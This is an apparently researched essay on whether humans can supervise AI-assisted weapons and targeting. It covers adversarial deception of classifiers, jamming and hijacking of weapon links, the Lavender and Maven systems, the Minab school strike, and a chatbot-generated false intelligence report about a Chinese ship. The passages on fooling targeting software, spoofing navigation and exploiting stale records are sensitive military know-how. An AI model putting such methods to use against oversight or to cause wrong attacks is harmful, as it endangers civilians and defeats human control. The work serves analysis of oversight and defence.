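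None of this shows that the PLA can carry out such attacks. *Decoding China's AI-Powered ‘Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare’* (2024), by the US think tank SCSP, cautions that there is often a significant gap between what the PLA writes and what it can do.

Soviet and Russian theorists have written since the 1960s about "reflexive control", which means feeding opponents information that leads them to choose, apparently freely, what the attacker wants. The theory fits AI-assisted targeting well. If an adversary's false input led software to recommend a strike and an officer approved it, the officer would have made this kind of choice.

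American writers recommend similar methods. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises the US government to invest in deception and counter-sensing, and to prepare to counter Chinese decision support systems. It also recommends talks with China on using such systems responsibly, to reduce the risk of miscalculation. The US military defines deception as misleading enemy decision-makers. Thompson's thesis, which is a student's proposal and not official policy, extends that definition to the trust those decision-makers place in AI.

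### Will a person notice?

Many people hope, with some reason, that a human in the loop will catch such tricks. In an article for IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher David Danks points out that changes designed to fool a classifier rarely fool a person. A person would not mistake the turtle for a rifle or be confused by a few pieces of tape on a stop sign. Keeping a human in or on the loop is a sensible defence if they can see the same input as the machine and have time to look at it.

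Danks also explains where this defence fails. Intelligence agencies collect far more images and signals than people can examine, so software selects what reaches an analyst. An analyst who sees only the result cannot tell that the input was strange. Requiring the software to show its evidence helps only if that evidence still exists. Some sensors now process data on board and pass on only what seems unusual, so the original image may be gone by the time anyone has doubts.

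The argument also applies only to tricks aimed at software. A good decoy fools people as well, and a false position looks the same as a true one on a map.

The field evidence gives little reason to be confident that people will notice a deception. Airline crews do notice that their warnings are unreliable, but many respond by inhibiting them, which also turns off real warnings about mountains. The Patriot crews of 2003 did not recognise false tracks in time, although those were accidents. The laboratory evidence also gives little reason for confidence, but it comes from students using simulators and games. RAND's desert test used realistic weather and a realistic camera, but it tested only software. None of these studies measured how often a trained weapons crew detects a deliberate deception.

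Researchers have paid little attention to this question. Fan and colleagues searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial attacks from 2021 to 2025 and found nine that dealt substantively with human factors, or about one in 1,000. They classified four as about trust, three as about ethics, two as about perception, and none as about keeping a human in the loop or the effect on decisions. They used keywords and automated text comparison to narrow the list before anyone read the papers, so they may have missed some, but even ten times as many would be about 1% of the list.

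*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) sensibly concludes that organisations should test human review like any other security control rather than assume it works. The result will depend partly on how much evidence the reviewer gets that the software has not already filtered. More evidence takes time to examine and bandwidth to send. Shaza Arif, in a 2025 article for The Forge, recommends using several independent kinds of sensor and keeping a human in the loop, but concedes that the human may slow a commander down, when speed was the reason for buying the software. Before a planned strike on a building, there is usually time to spend an hour on the original images. An air defence crew doesn't have an hour, so its independent evidence has to be on the screen before the attack begins.

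## What happens when an enemy cuts or takes over the link to the weapon?

Evidence on the screen helps only if the supervisor can act on it, usually by sending a command over a radio link or a network. An enemy who cannot fool the crew can try to block its commands or send false ones. Depending on how engineers programmed the weapon, it may then stop attacking or carry on with nobody able to stop it.

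### Four ways a link can fail

Approvals, vetoes and aborts are messages from a person to a weapon. To decide whether to send one, the person needs information sent back from the weapon, such as video, its position and whether it is armed.

If jamming, a hill or a destroyed relay blocks the link completely, the weapon can't receive an approval, a veto or an abort command. An attack that still needs approval then can't go ahead, but one that only a veto or an abort could stop can still go ahead.

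A delayed link can be as bad as a cut one. Suppose a weapon reports a target and fires ten seconds later unless it receives a veto. The supervisor has four seconds to decide if each message takes three seconds to arrive, and none if each takes five. Because the connection still works, the supervisor may not realise that the vetoes are arriving too late.

An enemy who takes over the link can also send the crew false status reports. The display might show a launcher on standby when it is ready to fire, or confirm an abort that the weapon never received. The crew then has no reason to send another command. In a similar but accidental case, sailors on the USS Gettysburg believed their data link was working when it had been down for hours.

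Finally, the enemy may take control of the link and forge approvals. This is much harder than drowning out the signal by jamming, because the weapon must accept the enemy's messages as genuine. There is little public evidence of it. Iran captured an American RQ-170 reconnaissance drone largely intact in 2011 and claimed to have taken control of it in flight. American officials blamed a malfunction, and nothing made public since has settled which account is correct.

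### What the weapon does without a link

An enemy who learns or guesses what a weapon will do after losing contact can exploit it.

| After losing contact, the weapon | What an enemy gains by jamming | Can it still make a wrong attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Aborts (disarms, lands or crashes) | Disarms every such weapon within the jammer's range, and may capture some | No, though a crash can hurt people |
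| Returns to base | Saves the target for now, and may find the base by following the weapon | No |
| Holds (circles and waits) | Gets time to move the target or shoot down the weapon | Not while it waits |
| Continues to a target that a person approved | Prevents the owner from calling off the attack | Yes, if the approval was a mistake or the situation has changed |
| Selects a new target | Removes supervision entirely, and can offer the weapon decoys | Yes, against anything the software mistakes for a target |

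Jamming disarms the weapon, at least temporarily, in the first three rows and leaves it unsupervised in the last two. An enemy trying to protect its tanks would rather face weapons that abort, but one hoping that its opponent will bomb a hospital or a friendly convoy would prefer ones that select new targets.

Designers do not always make a weapon abort when it loses its link, because aborting also stops good attacks. In an example with invented numbers, jamming cuts off 60 drones that an army has sent against targets people approved. In 5% of cases, something has changed since the approval that makes the attack wrong. If the drones abort, the army prevents three wrong attacks and gives up 57 good ones. If they continue, it carries out all 60, including the three wrong ones, some of which a supervisor with a working link would have stopped. If the drones instead selected new targets and got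 20% of them wrong, there would be 12 wrong attacks. Most commanders would probably let the drones continue against tanks at the front, but not against a building in a city.

It can be dangerous for a defensive weapon to do nothing when it loses its link. If an air defence battery ceased fire whenever it lost contact with headquarters, an enemy would jam the link before launching its missiles. Stationing a crew beside the launcher avoids much of this problem, because the crew can approve or stop a shot over a short cable.

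A weapon's response to losing contact can also change during a mission. A drone might return to base if nobody has approved a target yet, continue if it is seconds away from a fixed military target, and hold if the target is moving. An article from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, describes recent proposals to give machines rules like these, which set the conditions for continuing, rerouting, waiting or attacking when communications are poor.

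### What American policy requires

The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons set a rule for losing contact with semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, such as armed drones. If communications failed or degraded, the weapon was not allowed to select and attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. In the table's terms, it could continue to an approved target but not choose a new one.

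The January 2023 version no longer contains that rule. The closest equivalent is the Department of Defense's general rule that a weapon that cannot finish an attack within its commander's limits must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A weapon that has lost its link can only end the attack. But losing contact does not trigger this rule by itself, so a weapon that can still finish within its limits may continue the attack.

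The change may matter less than it seems. A drone that selects new targets when jammed has an autonomous mode, so the 2023 text generally requires senior officials to approve it before development and again before fielding. The 2012 version also allowed autonomous weapons after a review. However, the 2023 text drops a plain design rule that engineers could test, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

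Another change to the directive makes some weapons more dependent on their links. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, points out in *NOTEWORTHY* that it allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend a base without senior review only if people were at the same location and could shut the weapon down by hand. The new version drops this condition. The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show why the condition was useful. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* notes that operators had physical access to the system and could disable it before it hit more friendly aircraft. Remote operators would have needed a working link to do the same.

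Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for deleting a reference to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" from its policy. An official told the group that the deletion was for technical accuracy. The policy still addresses takeover by requiring designers to match cybersecurity and anti-tamper measures to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause.

All of this may soon be out of date, because on 5 June 2026 the White House ordered a rewrite of the directive within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Arizona senator Ruben Gallego warned in a letter to the defence secretary that adversaries could provoke incidents by manipulating systems that the military had fielded hastily (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but in early December the 2023 text was still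 the latest public version. The Pentagon must notify Congress within 30 days of any change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

### Cables and onboard guidance in Ukraine

At first, pilots flew most of the small attack drones in Ukraine by radio, steering by live video. Both sides responded with large numbers of jammers. Trees or buildings also often block the signal as a drone dives towards its target, which is when the pilot needs it most.

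One solution was to replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable that unwinds behind the drone. Russia began using such drones widely in 2024, and Ukraine followed. Radio jamming has no effect on the cable, so the pilot can watch the target and call off the attack until the last moment. This is close to ideal for supervision, but the spool adds weight, and the cable limits range and can snag or break.

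The other solution was to put guidance on the drone. The pilot picks out a target on the video and the software steers the last stretch, even if the picture disappears. A person still decides to attack but may lose the chance to abort. If the pilot realises two seconds after losing the link that the target is a civilian van and not a military one, the drone still hits it.

Militaries have a reason to make weapons more autonomous. The Congressional Research Service notes that autonomous weapons could operate where jamming or poor communications would stop traditional ones. Once software can follow a target that a pilot chose, letting it choose the target takes less engineering than it used to, but doing so removes the last human decision about whom or what to attack.

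### The test near Bakhmut

Ukraine may already have tested drones that attack without human control. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reported a test that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the drone maker Aero Center, said had taken place two years earlier. He was speaking at a press event held by the Ukrainian embassy in London. According to SOFX's *Ukraine's AI-Powered Terminator Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control*, ten quadcopters flew several kilometres to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator mode", in which onboard software found and attacked targets by itself. He described it as a one-time test.

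According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the reported toll of a couple of soldiers and one truck was based on later reconnaissance. If so, probably nobody watched the attacks live, and it would be hard to establish how the software had classified each target.

The account is plausible but unconfirmed. All the later reports rest on the word of Kokhanovskyy, who heads a drone company and has a commercial interest in showing what drones can do. The date is also uncertain. SOFX places the test during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's main counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian forces were attacking Chasiv Yar. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) calls this, "if confirmed", the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people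 in combat. Even if the account is confirmed, "first" is debatable, because a United Nations panel reported in 2021 that autonomous drones might have attacked retreating fighters in Libya, though it did not establish that they had killed anyone.

Ukraine bans its drones from choosing human targets on their own in the final stage of an attack, according to Tom's Hardware, but officials at the London event indicated that the government was discussing more flexibility with defence companies.

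A Russian attack in July 2026 seems better documented. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a drone sent to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station in the Zaporizhzhia region. It failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians, killing three. Forensic analysis indicated that the drone had no link to an operator. The article, which argues for a treaty, treats the deaths as a problem of responsibility because the operators had chosen a type of target rather than a victim. A link might not have saved anyone, since the drone apparently crashed because of a flying error and a remote pilot might have had only a moment to steer away. But a pilot watching the video could have seen people nearby and called off the attack earlier.

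### When every weapon has the same fault

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) was more worried about a fault that appears in many weapons at once than about a single crash, which can kill a few people. He starts from "damage potential", the harm a system could do before a person corrects it. A person in the loop who notices the first mistake can prevent the second. An autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and so could every other weapon with the same software.

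Suppose an army has 40 autonomous launchers with eight missiles each, and a software fault makes each one fire at friendly aircraft once a minute. If supervisors notice and send a stop command after two minutes, the launchers will have fired 80 missiles. If an enemy is jamming that command, the launchers will keep firing until they have used all 320.

Shared faults are also hard to detect from ordinary statistics. If 100 weapons each have a 1% chance of malfunctioning on any given day, and the malfunctions are independent, the chance of ten or more in one day is below one in ten million. If the malfunctions all come from one shared flaw, all 100 weapons malfunction together on one day in 100 and none do on the other 99. The average is one malfunction a day in both cases, so testers who reported only the average would miss the difference. An enemy who found the shared flaw could also choose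 when to trigger it.

Defenders of autonomy can point out that remote control relies on a link that an enemy can attack. A remotely controlled drone must accept commands throughout its flight, whereas an autonomous one can switch off its receiver after launch. Remotely controlled drones may also share radios, software and encryption keys, so one flaw could expose a whole fleet, as it could with autonomous weapons.

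Jamming a fleet that needs approval for every attack leaves it idle, which may lose a battle but does not turn the weapons on their owners. Remotely piloted aircraft also take more work to hijack than more autonomous ones. Defense One points out that an enemy has to replicate the controls of a remotely piloted aircraft, but only has to change the high-level instructions of a more autonomous one and let it carry them out. That advantage of remote control has probably shrunk, since an attacker can now use software to fly the drones it captures.

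Scharre's argument also depends on people noticing the first mistake. If every operator sees the same false information, they may all approve the same wrong attacks, much as two Patriot batteries in 2003 reportedly confirmed each other's error. A human check on each attack limits fleet-wide failure only if at least some operators have independent evidence.

The riskiest design is probably a weapon that selects its own targets and also takes orders or software updates over a network. An enemy who gets into the network can reach many weapons at once, and no person checks each attack. Switching off the receiver in flight blocks attacks over the link, but it also prevents the owner from recalling the weapon, and the enemy may still corrupt the software before launch.

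### Protecting commands and limiting permission

The usual defence against takeover is to authenticate commands. The sender adds a code calculated from the message and a secret key, and the weapon rejects any message whose code is wrong. A counter or time stamp lets the weapon also reject a genuine approval that an enemy has recorded and sent again. The weapon's status messages can be protected the same way. A display showing the age of the last genuine message would also warn the crew about delays.

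Authentication can also lock out the weapon's owner. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the identification modes into the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado, and a weapon with missing or outdated keys might similarly reject a genuine abort command. Giving each weapon its own key limits the damage if the enemy captures a weapon, but the army then has more keys to distribute.

Designers could make it easier to stop an attack than to start one. An approval might need codes from two stations, while either station alone could send an abort. A forged abort wastes a mission, which is usually better than a forged approval that kills somebody. But an enemy who could forge aborts freely could easily stop the whole fleet from attacking.

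An enemy who jams the link can block a command to stop an attack. Designers can prepare for this by making permission to attack expire unless a person renews it, so the weapon eventually loses permission even if no stop command arrives. How long permission should last depends on how quickly the situation at the target changes. If parked military trucks stay in one place for 20 minutes on average, and are equally likely to leave at any moment, 78% will still be there five minutes after approval but only 37% after 20 minutes. Permission to attack a bridge could last much longer, unless civilians use the bridge.

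The Modern War Institute article adds that a weapon should lose permission as soon as the evidence for it degrades, but regain it slowly. This is a sound response to an enemy who briefly restores a link to feed the weapon false data. It also makes jamming more effective, since short bursts of interference might keep a weapon from ever regaining permission. Commanders would have to accept some lost missions, or find and destroy the jammer, which gives away its position whenever it transmits.

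Area and time limits stored in the weapon before launch also work without a link. An area limit depends on the weapon calculating its position correctly, so an enemy who spoofs satellite navigation could lead it outside the permitted area while its computer still places it inside. A time limit is harder to defeat if the weapon carries its own clock.

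## How much did human approval check AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran?

A weapon that obeys every command will still hit the wrong target if the person in charge approves that target. In Gaza from 2023 and in Iran from February 2026, Israeli and American officers approved strikes on targets that software had helped to find, and in both wars some of the approved strikes appear to have been grave mistakes. Nobody has shown that an enemy caused any of these mistakes, and the pressure to approve strikes quickly came from the officers' own side.

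### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. Lavender is software that the Israeli military used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential targets for air strikes. A related system, the Gospel, marks buildings. According to Common Dreams, Abraham spoke to six intelligence officers with first-hand experience of such tools. They said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people and the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

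A person still had to authorise each strike. In a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), one officer describes normally spending about 20 seconds on a target, just to make sure it was a man. The army did not require officers to look at the raw intelligence or check thoroughly why Lavender had chosen someone, although it knew roughly 10% of the choices were errors. Some of the people Lavender marked had only a loose connection to a militant group.

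If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake. Checking that the target was a man would have caught only the women among them. A man with a loose connection to a militant group would have passed this check every time, however alert the officer was. Independent evidence was therefore the condition most clearly missing.

Reviewers also had little time, but only because the army chose to move fast. At 20 seconds each, one reviewer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour each, 100 reviewers would need about 46 eight-hour shifts, which a large army could manage if it were willing to wait. The same officer called the human reviewers a "rubber stamp", which suggests they were not very willing to overrule the software. The stop command was the only condition that caused no difficulty, because a reviewer could prevent a strike by not approving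 it.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It says the software's output is only advisory and people make the key decisions, according to a summary in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). It did not deny that Lavender exists, as Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI*. Both accounts could be true of the formal procedure, because an officer who approves a target after 20 seconds has still made the decision, but they differ on how much that approval checked the software's output.

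The accounts of six anonymous officers can show that some reviewers worked this way, but not how many did. The Guardian's report is not independent confirmation, because +972 had shared the officers' accounts with it, according to Fortune (2024). It is also unclear how many of the people marked by mistake were killed. Records of how long officers spent on each target and how many they rejected would settle much of this, but none are public. The Israeli experiments in which soldiers were wary of AI recommendations can't settle it, because no participants were reviewing a real target list in wartime.

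Commanders' standards may well have mattered more than the software. When a program estimates how likely someone is to be a militant, somebody has to choose how high that estimate must be before the person counts as a target. Suppose a strict cut-off lists 10,000 people, 4% of them wrongly, and a looser one adds another 10,000, 20% of them wrongly. The looser cut-off produces 2,400 mistakes instead of 400 with the same software. But without the software, staff would have to build each case by hand, and a commander could not add 10,000 people by changing one number.

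### What Maven does

In Iran, the United States used a decision support system with a wider role, the Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. It analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets. Commanders also use it to run operations, so one program can handle much of the process between raw data and an attack. The Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a long-term status, in March 2026, and it supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus.

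Maven used Claude, Anthropic's language model, during the first day's strikes, according to Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets*. An Anthropic official said the company had not validated that the model could reliably compile target lists and had no way of knowing how the military was using it, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*.

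American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war (Bloomberg Government, *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations*, 2026). That is one every 86 seconds on average. The total reached 13,000 after a month (O'Connor, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that "the final decision is always made by a human" (Harding, *AI at war in Iran*, 2026).

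The pace alone does not prove that officers skipped checks. Many people can review targets at the same time, and planners had probably prepared much of the first day's list before the war. A team of 125 people could complete a thousand one-hour reviews in one eight-hour shift, and the American military could easily staff such a team.

This defence weakens as a war goes on. A former senior military official told Washington Technology that after about two weeks a force has worked through its prepared list, and commanders start to ask, "how fast can you generate targets?" Reviewers then have to examine new targets as fast as the software and analysts produce them, and each rejection leaves the commander with one fewer target to strike.

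### The school in Minab

The best-known mistake of the war happened before that pressure had built up. A missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, at about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February, around an hour after the bombing began, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that investigators counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and some press reports said 175 or more.

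The school had once been part of a neighbouring military base. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a preliminary assessment by Central Command found that American intelligence maps did not show its conversion to civilian use. The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war* reports that officers set the coordinates using old data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, although the school had separated from the base in 2016. The school had bright blue and pink walls and sports fields nearby. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

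If these reports are right, human approval again failed for lack of independent evidence. Anyone who looked closely at a recent picture had a good chance of noticing a playground, but that evidence apparently never reached the person who approved the strike. That person probably had no reason to doubt the target, so the case is little evidence of whether people will overrule the machine. A link to the missile would not have helped either, because nobody seems to have known there was a reason to stop the strike.

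Whether there was enough time to check is harder to judge, because nobody has published when the school went onto the list. A building that became a school ten years earlier could have been checked at any point in those years. But if someone added it in the last hours before the war, along with hundreds of others, the reviewer may have had only a minute or two for it.

Maven's contribution is also unclear. The Arms Control Association says the school had been added to an AI-generated target list, but calls AI's role in the strike unclear. Democratic lawmakers asked the Pentagon in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and whether a person had verified it, according to a Common Dreams report on their letter. Neither question has a public answer. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar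 with the campaign who blamed human error.

### Official findings and repairs

The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but delayed a related intelligence review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which cites CNN. In May, Admiral Cooper conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile (Shalev). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, the Pentagon planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). The findings still appeared to be unpublished in early December, a month after the 3 November elections.

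A fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in a September report that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the damage did not come from a stray missile or an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*). This fits the explanation that an old record led officers to aim at the school. The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, argues that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

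The military changed the software before its investigation was published. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) cites a September Bloomberg report that Palantir had upgraded Maven to review its underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. Whether this would have saved the school depends on which sources the software checks. If it rereads the same outdated database, it will reach the same wrong answer with more apparent support. The check needs to use a source that someone else maintains or an image taken that week.

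The Decoder reports that some targeting experts hope for software that compares targets with public services such as Google Maps and sends anomalies to a person. This seems promising and easy enough to run on every target. But it would give an enemy a reason to label a barracks as a school on a public map, so a mismatch should probably lead to a closer look rather than automatically cancel the strike.

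### The Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that a false intelligence report had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war with Iran. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives the fullest summary. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

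Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and found the mistake. One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

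Human checking failed at first and then worked. The analyst missed the error, and so did the people who passed the report on and those who sent up the aircraft. They lacked independent evidence because they saw only the finished report, not the material behind it. The officials who finally caught the mistake went back to that material. They also had enough time, were willing to halt an operation already under way, and could still reach the forces involved.

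Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, though CNN's account does not show what the analyst checked. The term fits the later readers less well, because some of them may not have known that a chatbot was involved and may have trusted the familiar format of a military report rather than a machine. Teaching them to distrust AI would have helped little unless someone had also told them which parts of the report came from the chatbot.

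Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of where the data came from.

The late discovery of the error is only mildly reassuring. A boarding party takes time to arrive and can turn back, whereas a missile strike on a building might have been over before anyone reread the evidence. People are also more likely to double-check an alarming claim about nuclear components on a Chinese ship than one more warehouse on a list of a thousand. One catch doesn't show how often checking works, because nobody outside the military knows how many false reports went unnoticed. According to CNN, the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying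 AI-produced information.

### More targets, less review

The number of targets matters even if the software is accurate. Suppose a team has 100 hours a day for review, and 2% of the proposed targets are wrong. With 100 targets a day, the team can spend an hour on each. If it catches 80% of the two wrong ones, it lets through 0.4 a day on average. With 1,000 targets, it has six minutes for each. If it then catches only 20% of the 20 wrong ones, it lets through 16, so ten times as many targets lead to 40 times as many wrong attacks.

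Now suppose the larger list comes from better software, which is wrong only 1% of the time. The second team still lets through eight mistakes a day. Its commander could truthfully say that the new software had halved the error rate, even though wrong attacks had risen twentyfold. These figures are invented, but the same could happen in any force that buys targeting software without adding reviewers.

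Shereshevsky argues from legal theory that the volume of targets AI produces could let an army cause far more destruction without approving a single unlawful target. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many alone, partly because they could not find or process them all. In Shereshevsky's illustration, a human-led process might identify 100 legitimate targets in a year, whereas an AI system could produce 50 in a day. Better checking would not prevent the added destruction, because each approval would be correct.

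Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. He thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with military victory. That gives commanders a practical reason to ask for fewer targets, since the time they save by reviewing carelessly may not bring victory closer.

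### Is the software to blame?

Supporters of these systems can argue that software improves review because it can read every report on a site, while a tired analyst may read only a few. Shereshevsky accepts that AI may help armies tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The Minab case partly supports the argument for software review, because if a note identifying the school existed, software that searched for such notes might have found it.

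Evidence that AI has reduced harm is hard to find, though. In *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the monitoring group Airwars studied early American use of military AI in Somalia. It found that civilian harm rose after the US began using AI in targeting, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. AI may not have caused the increase, because the number of strikes or the rules for approving them could also have changed.

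According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Military Times, Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Image recognition has improved since then, and these figures would not explain Minab, where the known error was in a record.

Others argue that people's decisions explain the harm. Israeli commanders decided how much checking Lavender's lists needed, and American agencies failed to update their records. Such errors also happened before AI-assisted targeting. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because targeting databases still listed the embassy at its old address.

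This argument is strong as far as blame goes, since the software didn't stop anyone from checking a recent photograph. But the software may still have made a difference. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence behind the Minab strike, but that such systems amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. That seems about right, because a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day acts on far more of its old records than one that can strike 50.

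It is hard to know whether commanders would have done the same without the software. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would cause much less destruction without such systems or would attack as widely as human analysts allowed. Public evidence can't settle this for Gaza. The Minab strike could easily have happened without AI, but a shorter list of first-day targets would have given someone a better chance of noticing the school.

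### What an enemy could use

An enemy could exploit old target records to make its opponent attack the wrong place. If, hypothetically, 2% of military sites changed use each year, about 18% of ten-year-old records would be wrong. The enemy knows which bases it left years ago, and the opening strikes of a war show it which of those the attacker still believes are occupied. It can then make an empty site look occupied so that the attacker wastes missiles, or leave an error uncorrected and use the resulting deaths to divide the attacker from its allies. The attacker can defend against this by giving each record an expiry date, after which officers must recheck it before use, and by looking at a new image before striking a fixed site.

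Demand for targets also makes deception easier. When the target list is full, a decoy headquarters has to convince a sceptical analyst, but when commanders want 400 more targets by morning, it may only have to look plausible. An enemy can expect that pressure to grow a few weeks into a war and save its best decoys until then. The remedy is to let the list shrink when good targets run out and to avoid judging staff by how many they supply, although this is hard on commanders' pride.

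The weakness most useful to an adversary is probably that approvers cannot see the source data. In the ship incident, the chatbot drew partly on public information, which anyone can publish. There is no sign that anybody planted the error, but an adversary who did would have needed to get it past only the first step. The military's own staff would then have put it into an official format and passed it up the chain. An approver is much harder to fool this way if the report links each claim to its original source and marks machine-written passages, provided the approver has time to open the links.

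## How should a weapon be designed so that its supervisor can stop a wrong attack?

Supervisors work with the time, information and controls that designers give them. Some of the failures in Iraq and the Gulf began with design choices. Patriot's automatic mode gave crews few points at which to intervene, and the large screen on the USS Vincennes did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Better design can remove such weaknesses, but it usually slows the weapon, requires more staff or causes it to miss more targets. A change that helps meet one of the four conditions also often makes another harder to meet.

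### Three kinds of control

A widely used scheme for limiting autonomous weapons comes from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, describe three ways to control such a weapon:

- **Control over the weapon's parameters** restricts the targets it may attack, the area and time in which it may attack them, and the effects it can have. A fail-safe can shut it down outside those limits.
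- **Control over the environment** keeps civilians and friendly forces away from the weapon.
- **Control through human-machine interaction** means that a person watches the weapon and can intervene.

A warship's anti-missile gun might have three safeguards: it fires only at small, fast objects coming towards the ship, the navy warns civilian aircraft to stay away, and a sailor can switch the gun off.

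Of these controls, only human-machine interaction depends on somebody noticing a mistake in time. The others reduce the number of mistakes, which can prevent more wrong attacks than better supervision would. In the earlier invented example, the crew let through 384 of every 1,000 wrong attacks. A perfect abort link would lower that to 352. If limits on target type and area prevented 800 of the 1,000 from starting, the same crew with its old link would let through about 77, assuming the remaining mistakes were no harder to spot.

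Boulanin and colleagues conclude that in most situations supervision cannot be the only safeguard. Controls on the environment, such as fences and warning signs, are not enough on their own either. Armies put them around minefields, but they did not protect civilians well enough, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines. An enemy can also undo such controls by moving its forces among civilians.

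How much supervision a weapon needs depends partly on its targets. Boulanin and colleagues accept that a weapon that attacks only objects might, in a few narrow circumstances, do without a supervisor if the other controls give enough certainty. They think weapons that attack people would probably always need one, because a soldier can surrender at any moment and no limit set in advance can allow for that.

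Supervision also takes more people than its advocates may expect. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke in which the number of people needed equals the number of vehicles plus payloads (such as cameras or weapons), plus one safety officer. Four drones with one payload each would need 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 people, but armies generally want one person to supervise several drones.

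### Sharkey's five conditions

Sharkey gives five necessary conditions for meaningful human control. A commander or operator should:

1. be fully aware of the target area and its context when starting an attack;
2. be able to notice and react to changes since the planning stage;
3. take an active mental part in the attack;
4. have enough time to think about the target, the need for the attack and the harm it might do;
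5. have a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

The list covers time and the stop command directly, and active participation should make people more willing to overrule the machine. But it doesn't require evidence independent of the machine. A commander who got all their information from one spoofed sensor could still believe they were fully aware of the area.

Sharkey recognises the related problem that people judge by the evidence in front of them and ignore what is missing. In his example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until the observer looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf hunting his goats. A wider camera view would solve that problem unless an enemy had falsified the picture.

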